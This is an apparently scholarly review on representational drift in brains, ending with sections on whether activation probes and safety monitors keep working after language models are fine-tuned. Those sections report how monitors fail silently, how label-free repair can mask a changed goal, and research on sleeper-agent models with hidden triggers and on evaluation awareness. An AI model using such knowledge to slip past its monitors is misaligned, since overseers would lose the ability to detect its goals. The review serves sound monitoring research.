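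This is strong evidence against the simplest version of overwriting, in which memories are random and unrelated. Devalle and colleagues say that interference depends on how the stored memories are related, so a more elaborate version might fit, but they would still have to show that new experiences can reduce drift in it. Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel suggest another possible explanation, that novelty helps sustain the statistical learning that keeps codes stable. In that case, a dull routine could be worse for a memory than a varied one.

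Practice may keep a decoder accurate for longer in one brain area but for less time in another. In the medial prefrontal cortex, a week without practice had little effect on the performance of Muysers and colleagues' decoder.

### Drift with fixed synapses

The previous explanations all involve changes in synapses. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes that changes in the excitability of neurons could account for much of the drift on their own. Making an isolated neuron more excitable would strengthen its responses without changing which stimulus it prefers. But many neurons inhibit one another, so changes in excitability across a network could also change which stimuli its neurons prefer.

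Suppose three neurons respond best to directions of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and the middle one becomes so hard to excite that it falls silent. It had inhibited the other two most strongly at around 45 degrees. They now respond more to directions near 45, so their preferred directions might shift to 10 and 80 degrees. They also take over much of the signal the silent neuron carried, so a downstream readout can keep its old weights and still decode the direction almost correctly.

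In a simulation of 2,592 neurons, small daily changes in excitability produced about as much turnover as researchers had found in parietal cortex. A decoder fitted to one day's data performed poorly on other days, but one trained across many days stayed close to optimal. If drift works this way, the multi-day fitting suggested earlier would be much more likely to succeed.

The proposal predicts that a neuron's preference can move only so far, because the synapses stay fixed. Noisy learning would let it drift until any preference was equally likely, so this prediction could distinguish the two explanations. The evidence so far is mixed. In visual cortex, the similarity of tuning curves levels off far above zero, which fits a limit, though Hebbian correction could also help explain this. In the figure-eight maze, similarity fell almost to zero, which is harder to explain with limited shifts.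 Changes in excitability alone also do not obviously explain why preferences moved toward the one orientation that mice could see through their goggles.

### Whether drift is useful

Drift could be useful to the brain whatever causes it. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* (2024) lists three views of drift: that it is a "bug" the brain has to compensate for, that it enables continual learning, and that it gives memories a time stamp.

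*Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability* shows how a time stamp could arise. In this model, recalling a memory activates some of its old neurons along with whichever neurons are most excitable at the time, and learning connects the two groups. The mix of neurons then indicates when the recall happened. This works only if drift is gradual, because if every neuron were replaced overnight, today's activity would be no more similar to yesterday's than to last month's.

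Drift that builds up steadily contains information about time. With the 33-day time constant from the figure-eight maze, similarity would fall to about 74% of its starting value after 10 days and 55% after 20, so a researcher could estimate the time between two recordings. This doesn't show that the mouse uses that information. *Remembering the “when”* (2026) proposes that the growth and removal of synapses could encode a memory's age, but acknowledges that no known experiment supports or refutes this mechanism.

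One proposed explanation for drift is that it supports continual learning. Van der Veldt and colleagues describe the puzzle of how brains learn new things fairly well without losing old ones, even though their synapses and codes are so unstable. In *The brain in motion*, Mau, Hasselmo and Cai (2020) argue that drift could reflect a flexibility that helps animals update their memories. *Stability through plasticity* (2025) models a network whose synapses change randomly, but only in ways that leave its output exactly the same. The network learns nothing new, but these changes still move its memories toward sparser and more robust states.

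In *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022) found that the most active neurons in visual cortex tended to become less active over several days. In artificial networks, the closest match came from dropout, a training method that temporarily switches off randomly chosen units. Dropout stops a network from depending too heavily on a few units and helps it handle new examples. Drift might do something similar for the brain, but we would also expect the resemblance if highly active neurons simply had more activity to lose.

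These models show that drift can have benefits, but not that brains drift because of them. Random synaptic change and ongoing memory storage would both produce drift even if it were useless, so for now the by-product view needs fewer assumptions. To establish a function, researchers would have to change the rate of drift and test whether animals became worse at judging a memory's age or slower to learn something new. This is difficult to do without affecting learning directly, because the same synaptic changes may cause both drift and learning. For example, the extra hour in a new environment slows drift, but it also gives the mouse something new to learn.

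## Whether a decodable signal is the one in control

Even a decoder that never loses accuracy shows only that the recorded activity contains information about a goal. The animal may be acting on a different signal elsewhere in its brain. Practice and drift can also change which neurons drive a behavior, so a signal that controls a choice now may not control it a month later.

### Three claims about a signal

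A researcher who says that some neurons "encode the goal" could mean three things. The signal is decodable if a decoder can estimate the goal from the neurons' activity. It is necessary if behavior suffers when someone silences or removes the neurons. It is in control if changing it changes behavior to match the goal it now represents. For example, shifting the activity toward the pattern for milk would make the animal go for milk.

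Suppose a mouse can go left for milk or right for water, and two brain areas both signal its goal. Activity in each area, P and Q, is 4 above baseline when the goal is milk and 4 below when it is water. The mouse goes left if

y = a · P + b · Q

is positive, goes right if it is negative, and guesses if it is zero. On day 0, a is 1 and b is 0. A decoder can read the goal perfectly from P. Silencing P makes y zero, so the mouse can only guess. Adding 6 to P on a water trial changes y from −4 to 2, so the mouse goes for milk instead. All three claims are true of P.

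After months of practice, a has fallen to 0 and b has risen to 1, but P still receives a copy of Q's signal. The decoder works as well as before, but silencing P or adding 6 to it no longer affects the choice. A researcher who ran all three tests on day 0 but has since checked only the decoder would wrongly believe that P still controls the choice.

A signal can also control a choice without being necessary for it. If a and b are both 1, silencing P on a milk trial reduces y from 8 to 4, and the mouse still goes left, but adding 10 to P on a water trial raises y from −8 to 2 and reverses the choice. An area that keeps the mouse alert may be necessary for good performance even if it carries no signal for milk or water.

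A signal can also keep controlling behavior after an old decoder stops working, as happens when the code rotates and the brain's readout adapts. Whether a decoder still works is therefore not enough to show whether the signal it was trained on still controls behavior.

### When training history decides what an area does

Whether a mouse needs a cortical area for a task can depend on what it learned weeks earlier, as Arlt, Barroso-Luque and colleagues (2022) found in *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation*. Mice with their heads held still ran on a ball through a virtual Y-shaped maze. Horizontal bars on the walls meant the reward was in the left arm, and vertical bars meant it was in the right. In the simple task, the bars lined the whole maze.

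Some mice learned only the simple task, while others first mastered a harder version. In the delay task, the bars appeared only at the start of the maze, and a neutral pattern covered the rest. In the switching task, the meaning of the bars reversed several times per session without warning. The mice trained on the harder versions then moved to the simple task for 14 daily sessions.

To silence an area, the researchers shone a laser through the skull onto inhibitory neurons that respond to light. They targeted one spot per hemisphere in the parietal cortex, three in the retrosplenial cortex and, as a control, one in an area that processes touch. They kept the light on for the whole run. On other trials in the same session, they aimed the laser outside the brain, so they could compare each mouse with itself. The table shows accuracy on the simple task, where guessing would give 50%.

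| Earlier training | Parietal cortex silenced | Retrosplenial cortex silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Simple task only (4 mice) | 90% | 77% |
| Delay task (5 mice) | 67% | 62% |
| Switching task (5 mice) | 67% | 61% |

With the laser outside the brain, the groups did equally well, so the simple task was apparently no harder for the mice with more complex training. Silencing the touch area had little effect in any group. The mice with complex training relied more on parietal cortex for the full two weeks, but those trained on the switching task relied on retrosplenial cortex most in the first week. Silencing either area made little difference in any group when the mice only had to run toward a visible target, so complex training had not made the mice need these areas for everything they did in the maze.

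Arlt and colleagues speculate that learning the harder task builds a network that the mouse keeps using when the task gets easier. This could help if the task becomes harder again. After two weeks on the simple task, mice that had trained on the switching task could still switch back to the reversed rule within a session.

The team also imaged both areas in other mice and could decode the trial type from either area, even in mice that knew only the simple task, although similar mice hardly needed the parietal cortex. The signal was clearer in two mice with switching experience, whose individual neurons distinguished the trial types better and fluctuated together less. But the areas already held so much information in mice without that experience that Arlt and colleagues doubt the clearer signal alone explains why experienced mice needed these areas much more. They suggest that other areas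 may also have changed how they use the signal.

Arlt and colleagues discuss two earlier monkey studies that give clearer evidence of a changed readout. Both concerned MT, a visual area involved in seeing motion and depth. In one, monkeys needed MT to judge coarse differences in depth only if they had not trained on fine differences. In the other, training with moving dots made MT necessary for judging the motion of gratings. Neither study identified a change in the neurons' tuning. This is what would happen if a changed while P stayed the same, and no decoder fitted to MT could have detected the change in a.

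The mouse experiment compared small groups of different animals, so it doesn't show that one mouse's need for the parietal area changes over time. But it does affect how to interpret the silencing test in the original parietal experiment on drift. Those mice needed the area, but they had trained in a maze whose cue disappeared partway along. If the cue had stayed visible throughout training, the same test might have suggested that the area hardly mattered.

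### Motor cortex after a skill is learned

Learning can also make an area less necessary. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) trained rats to make precisely timed movements that did not require much dexterity. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training could not learn the movements. But damaging the motor cortex of rats that already had the skill had no discernible effect. On the first day back, each rat moved in the same distinctive way as before. Ölveczky (2015), the senior author, reported in slides from a talk that the damage significantly affected only one of 11 rats.

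Kawai and colleagues propose that motor cortex "tutors" deeper circuits, which can then perform the skill alone. *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* (Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky, 2022) supports this with a later experiment that separately silenced two inputs to the striatum, which is part of these circuits. Rats needed the input from motor cortex to learn the skill, but silencing it afterward had no effect. Silencing the input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, disrupted the learned movements, and the rats went back to pressing the lever in ways typical of their species.

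The stable motor cortex signals described earlier may therefore be decodable without being necessary for the behavior. Silencing motor cortex during training would have shown that the rats needed it then, but they no longer needed it once they had learned the task.

This result does not hold for all movements. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that animals trained to reach for a food pellet needed cortex both to start the reach and to carry it out, including the parts that took no dexterity. The researchers point out that these animals had to reach an exact location, whereas Kawai and colleagues' rats had to learn a time interval. The one rat clearly affected by the damage had also been unusual in moving precisely to the lever.

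The reaching study also silenced cortex suddenly, while Kawai and colleagues removed it permanently. After permanent damage, other circuits have time to adjust, which can make the missing area look less important than it was. Sudden silencing can make an area look more important than it is, because it can also disturb other areas that normally receive input from the silenced one. The rats' movements were unchanged on their first day back, so they probably didn't relearn them through practice, but other circuits could still have adjusted during recovery.

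In Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), Ölveczky said that many mammals, including humans, need motor cortex for fine, dexterous movements, and that his team had been among those who wrongly generalized from these movements to all skills. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution* (2024), Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues compared sequences that rats had practiced until they were automatic with sequences that followed external cues. They concluded that the role of motor cortex depends on how much flexibility the task demands. This matters for goals because an animal choosing among several needs more flexibility than one repeating a habit.

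### Raising the value of a juice

Silencing experiments have given conflicting results on whether animals need orbitofrontal cortex to choose between rewards. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, silencing part of it made choices between juices erratic. But in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) silenced the medial part in rats, and choices did not change. They had earlier found the same for the lateral part. The medial silencing did disrupt the same rats' behavior when each reward took more work than the last, so the method was effective. Differences in species or task might explain the conflicting results, and Arlt and colleagues' results make training history a serious candidate too.

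To test whether a value signal controls choice, researchers can raise the signal and check whether the animal chooses as if the offer had improved. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) tried this with monkeys in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*. This was difficult because neurons that encode the value of juice A lie among those that encode the value of juice B, so an electric current excites both.

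They got around this by using the way these neurons adapt to the offers. A neuron spreads its firing rates over whatever range of values the juice has in that session. An extra spike therefore corresponds to more value when the range is wide. If the current raises firing by δr, and the neuron's firing rate normally varies over a range Δr, the added value is

δV = (δr / Δr) · ΔV

where ΔV is the range of values for that juice. The same current should thus favor whichever juice has the wider range.

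Suppose a drop of A has a value of 2 and a drop of B has a value of 1. Offers of A vary in value by 4 and offers of B by 10. A current that raises firing by a tenth of its range adds 0.4 to the value of an offer of A and 1 to the value of an offer of B. One drop of A now has a value of 2.4, which 1.4 drops of B can match because the current adds the other 1. The monkey's choices should therefore shift toward B.

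The researchers ran 97 sessions with two monkeys. On about half of the trials, they applied a current of 50 microamperes for one second while the offers were on the screen. In both animals, choices shifted toward the juice with the wider range. Across sessions, the shift correlated modestly with the difference in ranges (around 0.34). But in 33 pairs of consecutive sessions, the researchers left the electrode in place, kept the same juices and changed only the quantities on offer, and the shift tended to change as predicted. The monkeys also chose faster under stimulation, as they normally do when the chosen juice is worth more.

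Stronger currents disrupted choices instead. When the offers appeared one after the other, stimulation at 100 microamperes or more biased monkeys against whichever offer was being shown. Stimulation during the second offer also made their choices more variable.

The weaker current is good evidence of control, because Ballesta and colleagues predicted the direction of the shift from what the neurons encode. The current acted within a single trial, on whatever the neurons encoded at that moment. The team had mapped the region with extensive earlier recordings in each monkey, but they don't state how long before the experiment, and they did not target the individual cells they had recorded. Their prediction doesn't depend on which cells encode which juice, so it would have been the same if all the cells for A had swapped roles with cells for B since the recordings. The experiment is therefore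 compatible with the long-term stability reported for orbitofrontal signals in mice, but it doesn't test it.

A value signal can also influence a choice without fully determining it. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys over 241 sessions. When two juices were offered one after the other, the monkeys favored the second. This bias was absent from the signals for each offer's value and emerged only when the brain compared the values. A decoder could therefore read both values correctly and still predict the wrong choice when the offers were close in value.

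### Reactivating cells from an old memory

Memory experiments come closer to testing the same cells at a later date. Neurons that are highly active during an experience switch on certain genes. Researchers can use these genes to tag the cells, then silence or excite them afterward.

*Memory engram stability and flexibility* describes both kinds of test. In one study, researchers tagged hippocampal neurons while animals learned to fear a place, and silencing those neurons later disrupted recall. In another, exciting the tagged neurons made mice show fear in a place where nothing bad had happened to them. The review gives no exact interval for either test.

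The longest gap it describes is from infancy to adulthood, which is a matter of weeks in a laboratory mouse. Adult animals normally can't recall what they learned in infancy. But when researchers tagged the neurons active during an early experience and excited them in adulthood, the animals behaved as if they remembered. The tagged cells could still drive the behavior even though the animals no longer recalled the experience on their own. In the example with two areas, this would mean that *a* was still above zero but *P* had fallen silent.

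Old cells can therefore keep a working connection to behavior for a long time, but this doesn't show that the animal would normally use them. A later study found that reactivating an infant memory let the adult recall it naturally from then on, so the test itself may have changed which signal was in control.

Neurons can also begin to control behavior after researchers identify them. The review describes cortical neurons that change during learning but don't help drive recall until weeks later. Blocking cortical activity during learning had no apparent effect on memory soon afterward, but memory was worse several weeks later. Testing whether these neurons were necessary for recall in the first few days would have missed their later role.

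Tagging also selects an unusual sample of cells. One study found that tagged hippocampal neurons had less stable place fields than their neighbors, while another found that tagged neurons had highly stable fields, so it is unclear whether tagged cells drift at the same rate as the rest of the population.

### Representations or dynamics

Some of the confusion about control may come from the idea of a representation itself. Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey (2022), in *Representational drift*, argue that the word implies an internal map of the outside world. A mouse that has learned to turn right after a certain cue doesn't necessarily need a map of the cue. Its neural activity only has to develop, from one moment to the next, in a way that ends in a right turn. In standard notation,

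x(t + 1) = F(x(t), u(t))

where x is the population vector, u is the input from the senses and other areas, and F describes how the network turns one pattern of activity into the next. On this view, drift is a gradual change in how the whole system interacts with its surroundings, and it matters little which neurons take part. They compare the neurons to the electrons in a metal, which move between atoms while the properties of the metal stay the same.

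The component a decoder relies on may not be the one that controls behavior. Suppose population activity has two components, and each time step halves the first and doubles the second. Early in a trial, the activity is (8, 0.5) if the mouse will turn left and (−8, −0.5) if it will turn right, so a decoder fitted then would rely mostly on the first component. Four steps later, the activity is (0.5, 8) or (−0.5, −8), and the mouse turns according to the sign of the second component. Reversing the first component early in the trial would not change the turn, but subtracting 1 from the second on a left trial would, because the resulting −0.5 would grow to −8.

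This is a good objection to judging control from a snapshot of activity, but it doesn't make representations unnecessary. Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey themselves grant that representations can help with flexibility and generalization, and that the term may suit some brain areas. The brain probably represents goals, for example. If a thirsty mouse finds its usual route to water blocked and takes another, something in its brain has to stay the same while its movements change. Ballesta and colleagues predicted their monkeys' choices by treating firing rates as amounts of value, and a purely dynamical account would need some quantity that served the same function.

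Drift can make a model of the dynamics fitted on day 0 out of date, just as it can a decoder, because both assign weights to particular neurons. To test whether the activity controls behavior, researchers still have to change it and see what the animal does, whether they describe it as a representation or as a path through a space of possible patterns.

### A test that would separate the accounts

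An experiment could compare an old goal signal with a new one. On day 0, researchers would fit a decoder to neural activity recorded while an animal chooses between several goals, in a task that separates the goal from the cue and the movement. The decoder's weights define a direction in population activity. On some trials, the researchers would add activity along that direction to confirm that this shifts the animal's choices. Without this step, a later failure to shift choices could mean that the decoder had never found the controlling signal.

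On later days, perhaps 10, 20 and 40, experimenters would fit a new decoder to trials without stimulation. On other trials, chosen at random, they would add the same amount of activity along the day-0 decoder's direction, the new decoder's direction or an unrelated direction. They would then measure how far stimulation along each direction shifted the animal's choices.

The rotated code from the earlier sections illustrates the prediction. On day 0, condition B evokes activity of (0, 4), and the brain's readout has weights (1, −1), so its output is −4. Adding (3, −3) raises the output to 2 and reverses the choice. By day 20, B evokes (−4, 0) and the readout has adapted to weights of (1, 1), so the output is again −4. Adding (3, −3) now leaves the output at −4, while adding (3, 3) raises it to 2, so the direction that controls the choice has changed. If the readout had kept its original weights,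 only adding (3, −3) would reverse the choice.

| Day-0 direction | Refitted direction | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts choices | Little effect | The old signal is still in control, and the new decoder relies on activity that merely accompanies the goal |
| Little effect | Shifts choices | Control has moved with the code |
| Shifts choices | Shifts choices | Both directions influence the choice, or they overlap |
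| Little effect | Little effect | The goal is decodable here, but something else now controls the choice |

Overlap between the directions would complicate the comparison. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, and only the refitted direction matters, stimulation along the old one should still have 60% of the effect. The researchers could avoid this by also testing the part of each direction that is orthogonal to the other. If neither direction had much effect when stimulated, the result would be hard to interpret unless the researchers confirmed that the stimulation still changed the neurons' activity as intended.

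Repeated stimulation might also train the brain to keep using the old direction, much as reactivation restored the infant memories. A separate group of animals could be stimulated only on the last day to check for this. The timing of stimulation within a trial would also need to vary, because the direction that matters may change during the trial.

The experiment would require stimulating chosen neurons individually while recording from many others. Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey mention using light to stimulate single cells as a possible way to manipulate drift, but the experiments they propose would change how fast the code drifts, not compare an old direction with a new one.

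None of the interventions described above makes the full comparison. Arlt and colleagues silenced whole areas, and Ballesta and colleagues stimulated a mixture of cells without tracking individual ones. The experiments with tagged memory cells come closest, because they target cells identified earlier. To complete the test, researchers would also have to identify the cells active during recall at the later date, stimulate those separately, and compare how strongly each group drives the behavior.

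## Goal representations in artificial networks under further training

The stimulation test at the end of the previous section would be much easier in an artificial neural network, because researchers can record every unit and change any of them. They can also refit a probe, a decoder fitted to the network's internal activity, as often as they like. They don't have to match cells across days, because no unit is lost between sessions.

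An artificial network in everyday use normally doesn't drift. Training sets the weights of the connections between its units, and developers usually freeze those weights before release. Apart from tiny numerical differences, the same input then produces the same activity next month as it does today, so an old probe still works. It may stop working if someone trains the network further. Developers often do this with language models, fine-tuning them on extra examples to change their skills or behavior.

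The studies cited below tracked signals for things like harmful requests, truth and character traits through further training. None of them tracked a goal representation, so their evidence about goals is indirect.

### Different weights, same output

The simplest network that can drift without changing its behavior has two layers of weights:

y = W₂ · W₁ · x

Here x is the input, W₁ contains the weights into the hidden layer, and W₂ contains the weights from there to the output. The hidden activity is h = W₁ · x. Take any matrix G whose effect another matrix, G⁻¹, can undo, and change the weights as follows:

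W₁ → G · W₁ and W₂ → W₂ · G⁻¹

The output is now W₂ · G⁻¹ · G · W₁ · x. Because G⁻¹ and G cancel, y is unchanged for every input, but the hidden activity has changed from h to G · h. The rotation in earlier sections is one example of G.

Suppose two inputs evoke hidden activity of (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the output weights are (2, 1), so the outputs are 7 and 5. Let G add the second unit's activity to the first's. The hidden activity becomes (4, 1) and (4, 3), the output weights become (2, −1), and the outputs are still 7 and 5. But a probe that kept the weights (2, 1) would now return 9 and 11, ranking the two inputs in the wrong order.

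Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, simulated a network moving among such equivalent solutions. The network had six inputs, 16 hidden units and two outputs, and its task had four examples. In the least constrained version, they changed the weights slightly at random at each of 100 steps, then retrained the network until it solved the task again. A decoder fitted to the initial hidden activity quickly lost accuracy. The rate of this loss depends on the amount of noise added, so the simulation shows that this kind of drift is possible but not how fast it would occur in ordinary training.

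Ordinary training is also noisy because gradient descent usually estimates the error from a small random batch of examples, so each adjustment is slightly off. As Braun and colleagues note, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov had already studied drift caused by this noise in linear networks in 2023.

Noise can also restrict which solution a network reaches. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, with input weight a and output weight b, and the task requires ab = 4. Small random changes to the weights cause a squared error roughly proportional to a² + b². This sum is 8 if both weights are 2, but about 64 if a is 8 and b is 0.5, so the balanced solution is much more robust. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that, in their linear networks, the solutions most robust to weight noise all have the same representational geometry. The hidden activity can still rotate, which is enough to make a probe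 trained earlier fail.

Most practical networks are nonlinear, which rules out many choices of G. In a common type of network, whose units output zero when their total input is negative, one can swap two units, or double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, without affecting the output, but most other choices of G would change it. More changes are possible if the network only has to give the same answers, rather than exactly the same output. Braun and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, then altered it until its hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. Its answers on the training images did not change. They had to search for this solution deliberately, so it is weak evidence about where ordinary training would lead.

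Gradient descent helps keep the output of these networks stable because it adjusts both layers to reduce the same error, so W₂ compensates when W₁ changes. The source of any such correction in the brain is still unknown.

### Learning one task after another

Further training usually teaches a network something new, and without precautions this quickly ruins its performance on earlier tasks, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Van der Veldt and colleagues point out that methods for preventing it differ in how they affect old representations.

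Some methods protect the weights themselves, either by freezing the part of the network that learned the first task or by penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for it. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite work by Kao and colleagues, who found that responses to old tasks stayed fairly stable with such a penalty. A probe trained before this kind of further training should have a good chance of still working afterward.

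Other methods protect only the network's performance. One restricts learning to changes that don't interfere with old tasks. Anthes and colleagues found that the responses of individual units can still change under this restriction while performance stays the same. Another method, replay, mixes examples of old tasks into the new training. If an early layer changes, later layers can adjust to it by training on the replayed examples, so they act as an adaptive readout. A researcher's probe is not part of this training, so it does not adjust.

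After further training, two networks could perform an old task equally well even though a probe fitted before that training still works in only one of them. Performance tests would not reveal this difference, so anyone relying on an old probe needs to know how developers trained the model.

It is less clear whether learning new tasks speeds up drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite a study by Pashakhanloo suggesting that it does in deep networks. Elyasaf and colleagues found that time in a new environment slowed drift in mice. But the mice had no new task with a measurable score, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

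### Old probes in updated language models

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the broadest test of old probes, using two fairly small language models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan fitted linear probes for four properties of a prompt: whether it was harmful, whether it involved high stakes, whether it contained private information, and whether a model should refuse it. Duan then froze the probes and tested them on versions of the models changed in up to 12 ways.

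The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example (such as a harmful prompt) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

Quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, caused a big drop in probe AUC in only about 1 to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning caused one in 43% of cases, or 54% when Duan fine-tuned a quantized model. In about 14% of the fine-tuned cases, AUC fell below 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable probe. Across all updates, 57% of privacy-probe tests showed a big drop, compared with 8% of refusal-probe tests, even though some fine-tuning specifically targeted refusals.

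*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found much more stability. Tsatsos fitted probes for unsafe requests to four base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, and applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own assistant, and the other had been trained on 800,000 examples produced with a separate reasoning model. The test prompts used similar alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person.

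The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A rotation of this size need not lower AUC much. If safe and unsafe prompts form two equal, round clouds of points, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. At 30 degrees, it keeps 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. On the successors trained on reasoning examples, the probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than this formula predicts. Part of the rotation may have been in the probes' null space, the directions they ignored.

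The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Tsatsos took the main prompts from the same collection that Duan used for the refusal probes. The refusal probes were by far the most stable of Duan's four types. The signal Tsatsos followed may therefore be unusually robust, and it would be risky to assume that a goal signal is equally robust.

A probe used as an alarm can also fail without a noticeable change in AUC, because AUC measures only how the probe ranks prompts, while an alarm also needs a cutoff. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the cutoff so that a probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and cutoff while switching to updated versions of public models. Across 18 comparisons, AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 and fell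 by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

This resembles the earlier example in which activity rose equally in both conditions, and the remedy is similar. In all nine comparisons from the first part of the study, resetting the cutoff using stored harmless prompts brought the share flagged back to about 1% without new labels.

How long a probe stays accurate may depend on when in training researchers fit it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted a new probe at each stage of training of two OLMo models, to detect whether a model was aware of being tested. Between the base model and the later stages, the probe's direction differed by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 degrees in the larger one. Among the three later stages, it differed by less than 4 degrees. A probe fitted after the first round of fine-tuning would therefore probably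 stay accurate through the later rounds better than one fitted to the base model. Muysers and colleagues found something similar in mice, whose neural tuning changed less once they had learned their maze.

### Refitting and the problem of labels

Optimists can argue that a failed probe is usually easy to repair. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC, so most of the information was still in the models and the old probes' weights were out of date.

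Duan also repaired old probes without labels. This involved running the same prompts through the old and new versions of a model, then fitting a matrix A that turned the new activity into the old. The repaired probe calculates

score = w · (A · h_new)

where w contains the probe's original weights and h_new is the updated model's activity. All 111 probes that needed repair recovered, although Duan's criterion was fairly lenient (regaining half of the lost AUC or exceeding 0.70). The method failed when Duan mismatched the prompts, so its success depended on the pairing.

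Comparing two versions of a language model also avoids the ambiguity that can misdirect a brain-computer interface's cursor after a long break. Researchers can run the same prompt through both versions, but they cannot test a brain's earlier state on a new trial.

Another approach makes the probe less dependent on particular units. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that use the similarity between a prompt's activity and the activity for a fixed set of "anchor" prompts. If an update rotated all the activity together, these similarities would stay the same, so the probe should keep working. Shire and Kim cite tests in which Bakker and Louizos updated Qwen2.5 models and some anchored probes changed less than ordinary ones.

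There is less reason to expect easy repair for goals, because refitting requires examples with known answers. Duan studied properties of the prompt, whose labels stay correct after an update. For example, a request for help with a crime is harmful whichever model receives it. But further training may change a model's goals, so labels assigned before the update may no longer be correct.

Repairing a probe without labels can also hide a change in the model's goal. Suppose activity of (4, 0) means that the goal is the user's approval and (0, 4) means that it is accuracy. A probe with weights (1, −1) gives 4 for approval and −4 for accuracy. Now suppose an update changes the goal from approval to accuracy on a large set of prompts. If researchers pair the two versions' activity on those prompts, they will fit a matrix that turns (0, 4) back into (4, 0). The repaired probe will return 4, incorrectly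 indicating that the goal is still approval. Using prompts unrelated to the goal would avoid this mistake, but the matrix might then be inaccurate for goal-related activity.

Probes can also need many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), a probe fitted with a million labels still had an error of 0.111 on the base version of the smaller of two OLMo-3 models. Fine-tuning made a probe for truth more accurate at every number of labels. But while people can label true and false statements in bulk, it is hard to see how they could do this for a model's goals.

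Researchers could instead train models to have known goals. Tsatsos describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents," models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then do something harmful. A direction that detected the trigger in one model also worked well in models with different hidden goals if they came from the same base model, but not across different base models. This supports the view that related models share directions, but a direction that works equally well for different hidden goals can't be used to tell which goal a model has.

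### Whether an old direction still controls behavior

Researchers can use steering to test whether an old direction still controls what a network does. They add the direction to the network's activity and check whether its output changes as expected.

Some studies follow such directions through training, as Anthropic's work on persona vectors (2025) did for character traits. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers steered a model toward a trait, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on them. For every trait, the change in the student's activity aligned with the steering direction within the first 1,000 training steps. But when the training data came from models steered in random directions, students aligned with those directions too. Movement along a direction is therefore not enough to show that a model has acquired a meaningful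 trait. The direction that represents a trait might also rotate during training, which would make movement along the original direction a poor measure of the trait.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) offers stronger evidence that versions of a model share directions that affect behavior. The researchers calculated the average difference in activity between a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and its base model, using prompts without a biasing cue. They then added this difference to the base model's activity as it answered separate questions that contained a cue. The rate at which the model followed the cue rose from 0.18 to about 0.87, while a random direction of similar size had no effect. The base model could evidently already respond to this direction. However, testing whether control lasts through further training would require adding a direction from the earlier model to the later one,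 and this experiment did the reverse.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment and found that in every model, the best direction for probing was not the best for steering. Suppose unit 1 averages 2 when a statement is true and −2 when it is false, unit 2 averages 0 in both cases, and an unrelated fluctuation adds the same amount to both units. The best probe subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, which cancels the fluctuation. But steering along that direction would also lower unit 2, whose average doesn't depend on truth. The difference between the true and false averages, which involves only unit 1, would be a better direction for steering.

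Probe directions and steering directions also differ in how well they transfer between models. Sadeghi and Becker moved both from one model to another using a linear map fitted on neutral text. Probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance accuracy available in the new model, but steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models. Two versions of one model should be more alike than two separate models, but the result suggests that a probe may stay accurate after further training even if steering no longer works as well.

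Training can also change behavior without a matching change in what a probe can find. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes an Olmo-3 model trained on writing code for 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning. In a test that required it to keep track of ten items, its recall of obligations from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%. Probes refitted during training showed no clear trend in how well they decoded the same kind of information, though according to the paper this doesn't prove that the information stayed constant. Of these cases, this one is the closest to the worry about goals, because an obligation is something the model is supposed to act on.

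Two other papers also suggest that fine-tuning can change how the rest of a network uses a signal, a change that a probe for the signal alone could miss. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their fine-tuned versions and argues that fine-tuning changes how models read out what they represent. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that after researchers build a steering direction into a model's weights, fine-tuning can restore the original behavior without reversing that edit.

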